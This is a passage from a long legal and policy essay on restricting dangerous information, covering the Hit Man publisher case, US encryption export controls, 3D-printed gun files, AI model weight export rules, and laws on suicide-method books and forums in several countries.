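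He agreed with Luttig that advocating crime and facilitating it are different. In his account, a criminal needs the desire to commit a crime, the ability to do it, and either a low risk of being caught or a willingness to ignore that risk. Advocacy can increase the desire, while information can both supply the ability and reduce the risk. Someone who wants to kill but doesn't know how may therefore be more dangerous after reading a manual than an expert with no wish to kill is after hearing a speech in favour of murder.

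Volokh nevertheless doubted that intent was a good way to decide which speech to protect. Jurors must guess at a publisher's purpose, and they may guess wrongly when they dislike the publisher or its politics. An intent standard could also make Paladin liable for publishing *Hit Man* while protecting someone who reposted the same text to protest censorship.

Volokh's own proposal would probably have protected Paladin. The publisher did not know Perry, the book had at least some lawful readers, such as novelists and curious people, and contract killing does not cause harm on the scale of a plague. That result is hard to defend because Paladin conceded that it wanted murderers to use its book. The concession also meant that no juror had to guess at Paladin's purpose, so Volokh's worry about guessing applies more to cases that might follow. Fagan (2000), in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, took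 a position closer to Luttig's. She would hold the publisher of a criminal manual liable when someone uses it as designed, but only if the publisher actually intended to assist crime.

### How much the precedent is worth

Hauprich thought the ruling was right on its facts but had to be limited to them, because later publishers were unlikely to concede so much. Even the families' lawyers called the case unique for that reason. On this view, Luttig's remarks about inferring intent from marketing and content were unnecessary to the decision, so other courts could ignore them.

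A second lawsuit weakened that objection. In September 1998, while *Hit Man* was still on sale, two men tried to kill an Oregon woman, Bobby Joe Wilson, after her former husband suggested that he wanted her dead for the insurance money. Wilson survived and sued Paladin for $4.7 million. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported in *'Hit Man' publisher sued again by a victim of manual user* (2000) that her complaint listed 23 similarities between the attack and the book, some as ordinary as the choice of shoes. She accused Paladin of aiding and abetting, and also alleged that the book was a defective product, a claim that *Winter* had made difficult to win.

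In the Oregon case, Paladin did not repeat its concessions. According to the Free Speech Center, the federal court still let the claims of aiding and abetting and conspiracy proceed in 2001, finding Paladin's intention clear from the book's content and marketing. So a court could rule against this publisher without the concessions. But this was a preliminary decision by a trial court about the same unusually blunt book. Paladin's insurer settled that case too, so no jury ever decided whether Paladin had intended to help murderers.

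Courts have been less willing to extend *Rice* to ordinary entertainment. In Louisiana, a woman shot a convenience store clerk, and she and her accomplice said they had modelled themselves on the couple in Oliver Stone's film *Natural Born Killers*. The clerk sued Stone and later died. In 1998 a state appeals court cited *Rice* and allowed the suit to continue, and in March 1999 the US Supreme Court declined to intervene. In 2002, after years of litigation, the Louisiana court applied *Brandenburg* and rejected the claim, in keeping with the limits Luttig had described.

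*Rice* has also gained some indirect support from the Supreme Court. Luttig had relied on *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), in which the Court allowed a state to stop union members from picketing an ice company to force it into an illegal agreement, because their speech was an integral part of unlawful conduct. *The 'speech integral to criminal conduct' exception*, a post by Volokh on his blog The Volokh Conspiracy, found that the Court did not cite *Giboney* between 1991 and 2005 but cited it six times from 2006. The justices have since treated such speech as a standard exception to the First Amendment, though they have not decided whether a manual for strangers falls within it. Volokh (2019) later listed crime-facilitating speech among the areas where lower courts use tests based on the speaker's purpose.

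Akselrud mainly objected that the Fourth Circuit had avoided *Brandenburg* by treating the case as aiding and abetting. An essay excerpted on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) raises a similar concern about criminal law. It argues that prosecutors should not be able to escape the First Amendment by charging solicitation instead of incitement, and that courts should ask in every case whether the speech caused serious harm or had an obvious potential to do so. That test might not have saved Paladin, since a reader had used its book in three murders. It would better protect the publisher of an equally distasteful manual that nobody had followed.

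## Export controls on cryptography

Until the 1990s, the United States regulated encryption as a weapon. Encryption uses a mathematical procedure to scramble a message so that only someone with the right key, which works like a password, can read it. Armies have long used it to hide their plans, and American intelligence agencies relied on reading other countries' messages. A State Department official, quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), said that the spread of encryption products would make this harder, and that terrorists and drug smugglers could use them too. Encryption software was therefore on the Munitions List, alongside tanks and body armour, and exporters needed a licence. The danger was that encryption would stop the government from finding out about people who planned to injure others, whereas a bomb manual helps people cause injuries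 directly.

### From a warning letter to voluntary review

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes for the United States, had little competition from universities until 1976. That year Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that others could overhear. This made encryption practical for businesses and private citizens, who had no couriers to carry keys.

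In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published much of this research. He warned that presenting cryptography papers at an international conference could break the arms-export law. Meyer wrote as an ordinary member and did not mention that he worked for the NSA, which denied prompting him. Stanford's lawyers worried that Hellman's students would struggle to fight a long legal case. At a conference that October, Hellman presented the students' papers himself while they stood beside him.

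In 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that requiring a licence for academic work on cryptography would be an unconstitutional prior restraint. The NSA turned to persuasion. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send the agency their cryptography papers before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but researchers could refuse. One member of the group, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented. The NSA had earlier obtained a secrecy order on one of his inventions, so he had reason to doubt its restraint. Like the government's earlier requests to magazines about the hydrogen bomb, the arrangement could work only with people willing to cooperate.

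In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. He was alarmed by a Senate bill that urged communications companies to make sure the government could get readable copies of messages. Friends posted the program on computer networks, and copies soon left the country. Customs investigators looked into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why, so no court decided whether posting a program online in the United States counted as exporting it.

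In 1995, MIT Press published a book of PGP's source code, the human-readable text from which a working program is built. The government did not restrict the export of printed books, and this one used a typeface that was easy to scan. In 1997, supporters exported a later version of PGP on paper, and about 70 volunteers in Europe spent more than 1,000 hours turning the pages back into a working program.

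### The book and the disk

The engineer Philip Karn set out to show how arbitrary the exemption for books was. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that includes source code for several encryption methods. The department replied that it had no jurisdiction over the book. A week later Karn asked about a diskette containing the same code, and the department classified it as a "defense article".

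Karn sued after two internal appeals failed. Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against him in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). Congress had barred courts from reviewing which items belonged on the Munitions List, so Karn had to rely on the Constitution. Richey assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment protected the code. But he reasoned that officials were restricting the diskette because of what the software could do, regardless of the ideas it expressed. The government therefore needed only an important interest and a rule that restricted no more speech than necessary, a much easier test than it would have faced for suppressing ideas.

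Karn replied that foreigners could already get the code from the book and the internet. Richey declined to consider whether this was true, because the president had judged that the spread of encryption would harm the country. Quoting a 1948 Supreme Court case about airline routes, he wrote that judges had "neither aptitude, facilities nor responsibility" for such decisions. He added that, without the restriction, foreign intelligence sources would have more encryption products to choose from. That is weak evidence of uplift, since a foreign government gets no better at hiding its messages by getting another copy of something it already has.

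Richey justified treating the book and the diskette differently by citing Karn's admission that the printed code took more time and effort to use. That difference is real for a casual user, who would have to type or scan the pages and correct the mistakes. But the government had said it was worried about foreign intelligence targets, and a foreign army can pay someone to do that work. Officials seem to have recognized the problem, because when they rewrote the rules in late 1996, they reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan. An appeals court sent Karn's case back in 1997 because the rules had changed, and it never endorsed Richey's reasoning.

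### Bernstein, Junger and code as speech

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method he called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper, in source code that filled fewer than four printed pages, and in plain English instructions. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export any of them. After he sued, it conceded that he could export the paper without a licence, but it still restricted the source code and the instructions. Restricting the instructions made it hard for the government to argue that it was regulating only what software does, because no computer of the time could run English prose.

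The Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein, two to one, in May 1999. Judge Betty Fletcher found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs, and that others can test those ideas by running the code. The government argued that source code differed from a recipe or a how-to manual because it could control a computer directly. Fletcher rejected the idea that "one drop of direct functionality" could remove constitutional protection.

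Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, called encryption source code a "building tool". He argued that most people who want it have no interest in discussing it and only want to keep their messages private. He was probably right about most users, but the licensing rules also restricted scientists who did want to discuss it, including Bernstein. His Snuffle code left out a component it needed, so it could not encrypt anything as written.

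The majority's holding was narrower than the slogan "code is speech" suggests. Fletcher wrote that much software is not expressive, and she did not rule out every kind of export control. She objected mainly to the licensing procedure. Officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy. They had to decide within 90 days or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline, and a rejected applicant could not go to court. The Supreme Court, however, had required film censors to decide quickly, to go to court themselves if they wanted to ban a film, and to prove their case there.

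On September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew this opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. The government then relaxed the export rules, and the court dropped the rehearing as moot. People still cite the opinion, in which three judges had ruled for Bernstein, but it is not binding precedent.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to teach students how computers work. The Commerce Department, which by then handled licensing, let him export a printed chapter of his textbook but said an electronic version containing the controlled code would need a licence. A trial judge ruled that the code was too functional to count as protected speech. The Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), comparing source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

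The Sixth Circuit did not decide whether Junger could post his programs, though, or whether the new rules were valid. It sent the case back for reconsideration under those rules. The court accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, but said the government must show that the harm is real and that its restriction would materially reduce it, which is the inquiry Richey had refused to make. *Junger* held that the First Amendment protects source code, but left open how much the government may still restrict it.

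### Why the government relaxed the rules

The rules loosened in stages. In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of nonmilitary encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Companies could export somewhat stronger products if they promised to develop a way for investigators to recover the keys. In January 2000 the government let companies sell retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a one-time review. Programmers could put source code online if they told the government where it was. The licensing system remained, but with very wide exceptions.

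The lawsuits may have hastened the second relaxation of the export rules without determining how far it went. The White House announced it four months after Bernstein's victory. But Bernstein had won protection for a scientist's source code, while the new rules also freed finished commercial products, which no court had ordered. The government had also beaten Karn, and Junger was still losing when the rules changed.

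Commercial pressure explains more. Online shops and banks needed strong encryption, and American software companies did not want to sell foreigners an inferior version. By 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to loosen the controls. The companies may have been unhappier than they sounded. In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reported that vendors had an incentive not to complain because they depended on the officials who granted licences.

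The companies' case was much stronger because customers could get encryption from other countries. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. When a customer bought one of these instead of an American product, an American company lost money and the customer still got the encryption that the controls were supposed to deny. Before 2000, the rules had a general exception for software already available from foreign sources, but officials had excluded encryption from it. They had known about the availability argument for years and relaxed the controls when ignoring it became expensive.

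The controls were also hard to enforce, mainly against individuals. One person could post PGP and let strangers copy it, but a large software company could not risk breaking the law. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, produced a version with weaker encryption for export. The rules kept strong encryption out of the products that ordinary foreigners used, but anyone determined to have it could find PGP. Volokh expected damages against publishers to have the same uneven effect.

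### The weak ciphers that outlived the rules

Netscape's export version was weaker because it used shorter keys. Each extra bit (binary digit) doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. A 40-bit key, the usual export limit in the early 1990s, has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found a 40-bit key by trying possible values on about 120 workstations for eight days. A 128-bit key has about 300 million billion billion times as many possible values as a 40-bit key.

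American websites supported the weak ciphers so that foreign customers could connect, and many kept supporting them long after the rules changed. In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK. An attacker able to intercept a connection could trick some browsers and websites into using an export-grade key, even though both supported strong encryption. The researchers could break such a key in several hours with about $100 of rented computing. More than a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable, and the researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's public website.

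Logjam, announced two months later, was a related flaw in the way two computers agree on a key. About 8 percent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. Many of them used the same number in their calculations, so after a week of preparation the researchers could break a connection in about a minute. Neither team reported that criminals had used these attacks, and an attacker had to be able to intercept traffic. But a restriction meant to keep foreign messages readable left Americans exposed 15 years after the government abandoned it.

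### Did defenders gain more than attackers?

The best argument for releasing strong encryption is that it helps defenders more than attackers. A shopper can protect a credit card number with the same software a smuggler uses to hide a delivery, and there are far more shoppers than smugglers. The Ninth Circuit made a version of this argument when it noted how easily others could intercept emails and phone calls, and suggested that encryption might restore some lost privacy. Publishing encryption methods also improves them. Cryptographers design them to stay secure even if an enemy knows everything except the key, so they can invite others to look for weaknesses.

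Some criminals still escape because investigators cannot read their messages, and the crimes that strong encryption prevented are hard to count, so the two are hard to compare. But the argument seems right for encryption, because the defence is cheap, it works as soon as someone installs it, and attackers with the same knowledge usually cannot undo it.

Most dangerous knowledge lacks the defensive advantages of cryptography. Knowing how a bomb works, even a hydrogen bomb, does not protect people from it. A virus's genetic sequence can help defenders design a vaccine, but they must then test it, manufacture it and persuade millions of people to take it, while an attacker may need to release the virus only once. Software vulnerabilities are an intermediate case, because publishing one helps defenders only if they install a fix before attackers use it. The outcome of the encryption dispute is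 therefore little reason to expect that releasing other dangerous knowledge will turn out well.

### Files for printing guns

The book-and-disk dispute returned in 2013, when a Texas company called Defense Distributed published files for making a plastic pistol on a 3D printer. The State Department made the company remove them under the same arms-export rules it had used against Karn and Bernstein. The department settled the resulting lawsuit in 2018 and agreed to allow publication, but several states objected. New Jersey adopted a form of vetted access, making it a crime to give digital instructions for printing a gun to anyone in the state who was not a registered or licensed manufacturer.

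In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, argued that all computer code is speech. They lost in the Third Circuit in February 2026. Judge Cheryl Krause accepted that the First Amendment can cover code but held that it does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. To decide whether the First Amendment covers a piece of code, a court must consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what it communicates.

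Krause rejected the comparison with a musical score because a score cannot carry out a task that expresses nothing. She preferred a comparison from *Winter*, the mushroom case, in which the judges likened an aeronautical chart to a compass. She also borrowed an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who pointed out that robbing a bank is an effective way to teach bank robbery, but nobody has a free speech right to do it.

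The Third Circuit did not decide whether these particular files are speech. The complaint listed file types and general subjects without explaining what each file did or which ones the law covered. Some, such as text files about federal gun laws, were plainly lawful to share. The trial judge had invited the plaintiffs to add details, but they declined, so the court upheld the dismissal.

Each side has described the decision in its own favor. Everytown Law (2026), which litigates for gun control, said the court found no constitutional barrier to regulating the files. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) attributed the loss to technicalities and supposed gaps in the facts. The foundation explains the loss more accurately, though the plaintiffs could have filled those gaps. The new test makes such cases harder for publishers,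 who must now prove that their code has an expressive use.

In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code automatically or only with further evidence that it is expressive. The appeals courts seem to differ, since the Sixth Circuit protected source code in general, while the Third Circuit examines each use individually. New Jersey at first chose not to respond, but the Supreme Court requested a response on September 24, and the state filed its opposition on November 25 (*Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026). By December 2, the Court had not said whether it would take the case.

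### AI model weights

Weights are the numbers that store what an AI model learned in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model and change it without the developer's involvement. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule restricted chip exports and required licences to export the weights of certain advanced models that their developers had kept private.

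The rule's threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it exempted open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and private models less powerful than the best open ones, however much computing went into them. The bureau had therefore built the availability argument into the rule, whereas the officials who controlled encryption had refused to consider it. If a foreign company published a better open model, the rule would automatically release every weaker American model from control. That can happen quickly. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reported that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, in July 2026.

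The rule never took practical effect. Companies were to comply from May 15, 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. A senior official told staff not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The regulations were still on the books, however, and another law firm, Pillsbury, advised exporters to keep checking whether their weights fell under them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the regulations on November 19, 2026. The new rule tightens controls on advanced chips and on foreign data centres that rent computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. This moves control back to the materials, which are much harder to copy than a file.

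The 2025 control largely avoided the code-as-speech question, because it covered only weights that companies were keeping secret anyway. A licence requirement for publishing weights would raise that question directly. Rozenshtein (2024) argued in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights work mainly as instructions for machines, while programmers use source code to exchange ideas. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concluded that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. An essay in Lawfare argued instead that large language models are models of expression and have a clear claim to count as pure speech.

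Rozenshtein's distinction fits the Third Circuit's test better. Researchers study weights to learn how models work, so a developer who published them for this purpose would have some evidence of expressive use under that test, although a person cannot read billions of numbers the way a cryptographer reads Snuffle. The same file would also let other people run the model, so a court would face the disagreement between Fletcher and Nelson again, this time over something even fewer people can read.

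Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but still recommends building free speech protections into any licensing system. Based on the Ninth Circuit's objections to the encryption rules, these might be clear criteria, a firm deadline and a prompt appeal to a judge. The timing would matter even more than it did for Snuffle because developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A licensing office would have to decide before release, when it knew least about how people would use the model.

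## Books and websites that describe suicide methods

The direct victim of a misused book about suicide methods is usually the reader, whereas a bomb manual endangers strangers. The publisher can therefore claim to be respecting the reader's choice rather than helping an attacker. A librarian who asks why someone wants the book may be offering help, not screening for a threat. Suicide is not a crime in France, the United States, Australia or the United Kingdom, so laws against helping criminals don't fit these books well. The four countries have very different rules.

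### The case for publishing

Right-to-die campaigners wrote most of the well-known books. Derek Humphry, a British-born journalist, helped his terminally ill wife die in 1975 and later co-founded the Hemlock Society, an American right-to-die group. He wrote *Final Exit* (1991) for people with terminal illnesses, and it topped the New York Times advice bestseller list.

Campaigners argue that dying people are entitled to decide when their suffering should end. Without reliable information, some die violently, survive with injuries, or ask relatives for help, which exposes the relatives to prosecution. ADMD (2023), a French right-to-die association, quotes former justice minister Robert Badinter, who told a parliamentary inquiry in 2008 that everyone is master of their own body. He concluded that neither suicide nor complicity in it should be a crime.

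Some campaigners add that people find it easier to go on living when they know they could end their lives. Evidence from Oregon, which has let doctors prescribe lethal drugs to some terminally ill adults since 1997, gives this a little support. About a third of the people who get a prescription never take the drugs, though some of them die of their illness first.

But Oregon vets access by requiring doctors to confirm that the patient is dying and is capable of making the decision. A bookshop makes no such check, and sells the same text to a cancer patient and to a physically healthy person whose depression might lift in a month. The campaigners' argument was stronger in 1991, when no American state gave dying people a lawful alternative.

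### France after *Suicide, mode d'emploi*

In 1982 the Paris publisher Alain Moreau brought out *Suicide, mode d'emploi* ("Suicide, a user's manual") by Claude Guillon and Yves Le Bonniec. It combined a history of suicide with a guide to methods. By August it had sold 40,000 copies and police were blaming it for the deaths of two men in their twenties, according to NZPA's *Book blamed for suicides*. Moreau refused to withdraw it, saying people who wanted to kill themselves should not have to use more horrible methods.

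In June 1983 the Senate passed a bill by Senator Étienne Dailly against inciting or aiding suicide, but a committee of the National Assembly blocked it, and getting a law took a change of majority and another four years. Dailly's report on the final version, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles* (1987), explains how the deputies had narrowed it. They replaced "incitement and aid" with "provocation" to avoid being drawn into the question of euthanasia. They also refused to cover indirect publicity for suicide methods, and wanted the offence to require an explicit wish to incite suicide. Dailly regretted this, since he thought insidious propaganda was sometimes the most effective kind, but he recommended accepting the text because the matter was urgent.

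The Sénat's *Proposition de loi tendant à réprimer la provocation au suicide* (1987) sets out the law's two parts. The first punishes provoking a suicide or attempted suicide with up to three years in prison, or five if the victim is under 15. The second applies the same three-year maximum to "propaganda or publicity", in any form, for products, objects or methods recommended as ways to kill oneself. Courts can also seize and destroy the offending documents.

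French courts then applied the second part more broadly than the deputies seem to have intended. In December 1992 a Paris court fined the head of the book distributor Inter-Forum 30,000 francs over *Final Exit* and ordered the seized copies destroyed, according to the justice minister's reply to Barrot (1992), in *Question écrite n° 64743*. Five years later Le Monde distributed an issue of Benetton's magazine Colors as a supplement, with a short item about *Final Exit* that gave an address where readers could get the book. It is hard to see an explicit wish to incite suicide in such a brief notice, but an appeals court fined the newspaper's director and Oliviero Toscani, the photographer who ran Colors, 10,000 francs each for propaganda, as Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Suicide : information = propagande* (2001) reported.

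The law was much harder to apply to the book that had provoked it, *Suicide, mode d'emploi*. In March 1994 an investigating judge dismissed the case because the book was first published before the law was passed. Prosecutors appealed, arguing that each later sale or advertisement was a new act, according to the minister's reply in *Question écrite n° 10136* (Godfrain, 1994). The authors and publisher went on trial in February 1995, when the book was 13 years old and had sold more than 100,000 copies.

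Long before that, a court had convicted one of the authors under an existing French law against failing to help a person in danger. A reader had written to him about his wish to die, the author had replied with advice, and the reader had killed himself. France's highest court upheld the conviction in 1988. In the letter, the author gave tailored help to someone he knew was in danger, whereas the book went to tens of thousands of strangers.

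### Australia's two restrictions

Australia was the first to legislate on suicide material online. In 2005, its Parliament made it an offence to use a phone or the internet to send material that incites suicide, or that promotes or teaches a particular method, if the sender intends it to be used that way. The penalty is a fine. The law exempts public debate about euthanasia and campaigns to change the law, as long as the speaker does not intend the material to help anyone die.

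These offences did not stop anyone from selling a printed book. In 2006 Philip Nitschke, an Australian doctor who campaigns for the right to die, and Fiona Stewart published *The Peaceful Pill Handbook*. Australia's Classification Board at first allowed adults to buy it. The attorney-general and an anti-abortion group asked for a review, and in February 2007 the Classification Review Board refused to classify the book, which made it illegal to sell. Because suicide is lawful, the review board could not ban the book for instructing readers in it, so it relied on the book's instruction in crimes, including drug offences. New Zealand also banned the book at first, but in 2008 allowed adults to buy an edited edition in a sealed wrapper.

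The online offences later affected doctors and patients involved in legal assisted dying, whom Parliament had not had in mind. Between 2019 and 2023, voluntary assisted dying became available under medical supervision in every Australian state. Nicholas Carr, a Melbourne doctor, asked the Federal Court whether he could discuss it with patients by phone or video. In November 2023 the court ruled that voluntary assisted dying counts as suicide under the federal law, so a doctor who gave certain information remotely could be committing a crime. A patient in a remote town might therefore have to travel to discuss it with a doctor in person, which was legal.

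### What happened after *Final Exit*

Americans could buy *Final Exit* freely, so researchers could look for its effects. *Increase in Suicide by Asphyxiation in New York City* (Marzuk, Tardiff and colleagues, 1993) compared the city's suicides in the year before the book's publication with those in the year after. Deaths by the form of asphyxiation that the book recommended rose from 8 to 33, and investigators found a copy at the scene of nine of the 33 deaths. Suicides by other methods and the overall suicide rate did not change significantly.

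A national study, *Increase in fatal suicidal poisonings and suffocations* (1994), compared suicides in 1990 and 1991. Deaths by the same form of asphyxiation rose 30.8 percent, from 334 to 437. Deaths by poisoning, which the book also recommended, rose 5.4 percent, from 3,143 to 3,314. The researchers found no change in the number of suicides by any other method or in the total.

Chance alone would rarely move a yearly count of 334 by more than about 50, so an increase of 103 almost certainly had a cause. For poisonings, chance could explain a change of up to about 160, so the increase of 171 is much weaker evidence. The book is the most obvious explanation for the first increase, given the timing and the copies in New York. But newspapers and television covered the book heavily, and some people may have learned about the method without reading it.

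The figures cannot show whether the people who died would otherwise have killed themselves by another method. A right-to-die campaigner could count such a change of method as a benefit if the deaths were less violent. The unchanged national total is weak evidence that the book changed only the method. About 31,000 Americans a year died by suicide at the time, and chance can easily move a total of that size by 500 from one year to the next. The total could have looked the same even if the book had caused all 274 additional deaths by asphyxiation and poisoning.

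Substitution also matters when someone switches from a method that people often survive to one they rarely survive. In 2002, Owens, Horrocks and House reviewed 90 studies of people who had harmed themselves and found that between 0.5 and 2 percent died by suicide within a year and somewhat more than 5 percent within nine years. Most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide, so a book that makes attempts deadlier causes deaths even if it never persuades anyone to attempt suicide.

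The totals also do not separate the readers Humphry wrote for from other readers. An additional death might be that of a cancer patient with a week to live or of a healthy 30-year-old, and most people would judge the book very differently in the two cases.

### Small obstacles

Many people in a suicidal crisis who cannot get one description of a suicide method do not keep looking for another, contrary to the assumption behind the availability argument. The best evidence for this comes from attempts to make the physical means slightly harder to get.

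The largest effect followed Britain's replacement of the poisonous gas in household pipes with natural gas in the 1960s and 1970s, which was not done to prevent suicide. Domestic gas had accounted for more than two in five suicides in England and Wales, and those deaths almost disappeared. Clarke and Mayhew reported in the 1980s that total suicides fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicide was increasing in most of Europe. The method had been so common that its removal noticeably lowered the total, an effect that could not have been expected in the *Final Exit* studies. Some people must have switched methods, but evidently many did not.

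In September 1998 the UK limited how many tablets of common painkillers shops could sell in one pack. This was a very small obstacle, because anyone could buy a second pack in another shop. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, a systematic review, reports that suicides by the main painkiller fell by an estimated 43 percent in England and Wales by 2009, while suicides by other methods barely changed. Between 2005 and 2007 the UK also withdrew a prescription painkiller. Suicides involving it fell by 61 percent, and suicides by other methods fell slightly, whereas they would have risen if people had switched methods.

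Researchers dispute how much of the first decline the pack limits caused. Morgan and colleagues (2007) found that deaths from the painkiller had fallen from 212 to 154 a year, but after comparing this with trends in other fatal poisonings, they saw little evidence that the rules were responsible. As with the book, the effect is hard to isolate, because health rules usually take effect everywhere at once, leaving no control group. According to a comparison of the UK and Ireland, the benefits seen in England and Wales did not appear in Scotland. The later figures make it more likely that the limits reduced deaths, though probably by less than the headline percentage.

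Small obstacles plausibly work because many overdoses involve little planning. In interviews described in a short report on hospital patients in England, most people treated for overdoses had planned for only a very short time, and they had often used tablets they already had. The report estimates that overdoses of the painkiller alone still bring people to hospital in England about 50,000 times a year, so the limits have reduced deaths much more than attempts.

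Applying this to information requires a further inference. If finding a method takes an hour, the worst of the crisis may pass in that hour, as it may on the way to a second shop. But a pack limit applies to every purchase, while a person who has read about a method still knows it in the next crisis. This suggests that withholding information matters most before a person's first crisis, though no study has tested that directly. A person who has been planning for months will probably find the information anyway.

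### Encouraging and assisting: State v. Melchert-Dinkel

William Melchert-Dinkel, of Minnesota, posed as a young, suicidal nurse on suicide websites. He won people's trust, urged them to kill themselves and falsely promised that he would die too. Mark Drybrough, 32, of Coventry, England, died in 2005 after weeks of messages, and Nadia Kajouji, 19, of Ottawa, died in 2008. A judge convicted Melchert-Dinkel of advising and encouraging both suicides under a Minnesota law that made it a crime to intentionally advise, encourage or assist another person's suicide.

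In March 2014 the state's Supreme Court reversed the convictions in an opinion reproduced in FindLaw's *State of Minnesota v. William Francis Melchert–Dinkel*. Prosecutors had argued that his words were speech integral to a crime, the exception that had helped the families in the *Hit Man* case. The court rejected this argument because suicide was not a crime in Minnesota, England or Canada, and the US Supreme Court had never extended the exception to harmful but legal conduct. It also held that he had not incited "lawless action", because suicide was not a crime, and that his lies were not fraud, because he had gained nothing of material value from them.

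The court therefore applied its strictest test, under which a law must serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. It found that preserving life was a compelling interest. The ban on "assisting" passed because assistance means giving a person what they need to die, and because the law covered only help aimed at a particular individual. Speech alone could count as assistance if it taught that individual a method. The bans on "advising" and "encouraging" failed because they could cover someone who defended suicide in a conversation, which is an opinion on a matter of public concern.

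One judge dissented in part, warning that if instruction counts as assistance, publishing a book about suicide methods might be a crime. The majority replied that the law was "only concerned with speech directly targeted at an individual". *Final Exit* can therefore still be sold in Minnesota, but explaining the same method to a reader who writes in is a crime. The French courts had reached a similar result over the author's letter.

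In his blog post *Minnesota Supreme Court Reverses Conviction for Assisting Suicide Online* (2014), the legal scholar Eric Goldman praised the judges for resisting the temptation to punish a reprehensible man under a "poorly worded archaic statute". The ruling is careful as free speech law, but it fits the facts awkwardly. Melchert-Dinkel's victims could have found a method in many places, but he added weeks of false friendship and pressure. The court protected most of that conduct while still allowing prosecution for providing a method. Volokh's distinction between supplying the desire for an act and supplying the ability works poorly when the target is ambivalent, like Drybrough, whose last message said that he kept hoping things might change.

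The case went back to the trial judge, who convicted Melchert-Dinkel of assisting Drybrough's suicide and attempting to assist Kajouji's. An appeals court upheld only the first conviction in 2015. Kajouji had rejected his advice and followed her own plan. Prosecutors used the same law against Final Exit Network, a right-to-die group that Humphry helped found, over its guidance to a Minnesota woman who died in 2007. A jury convicted the organisation in 2015 and a judge fined it $30,000. The legal distinction between publishing a book and advising an individual therefore also applies to people who act from compassion.

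Other American courts have been more willing to punish encouragement. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who as a teenager had pressured her boyfriend by phone and text message to go through with his suicide.

### From the Suicide Act to the Online Safety Act

British authorities confronted a suicide manual before France did. The advice in *Suicide, mode d'emploi* drew on the work of Exit, a British right-to-die society that sent its members a booklet on methods. Police linked the booklet to a number of deaths, and the attorney-general asked the High Court to declare that supplying it broke the Suicide Act 1961, which had decriminalised suicide but made it an offence to help someone else die. Mr Justice Woolf refused in 1983, holding that a supplier would be guilty only if it intended the booklet to help someone who was contemplating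 suicide, and if reading it did in fact help or encourage such a person.

Parliament removed the second condition in 2009. The offence now covers any act that could encourage or assist suicide, if the person intends it to do so. A publisher without that intent can still sell a book about suicide methods. Nobody has to die, and the defendant need not be able to identify who might be affected, so a message to an anonymous crowd can be enough. The maximum sentence is 14 years. Britain therefore punishes the encouragement that Minnesota's court protected.

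The Online Safety Act 2023 requires services where users post material to assess the risk that people in the UK will encounter illegal suicide content, and to remove it quickly once they know about it. Ofcom (2026), the regulator, says that specific or instructional information about methods is likely to count as assistance if someone posts it intending to assist suicide. Telling another user "you should do it" could count as encouragement.

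In April 2025, Ofcom opened its first investigation under the Act, into a US-based suicide forum that it declines to name. Campaigners have linked the forum to more than 130 deaths in the UK, and Molly Rose Foundation's *Ofcom fines online suicide forum* quotes bereaved families who put the number at 164 or more. These figures count people known to have used the forum, so they don't show how many would have lived without it. Ofcom found guides to methods that had been on the forum for years. The operator had pinned or reposted some of them, which makes it hard for the operator to claim ignorance.

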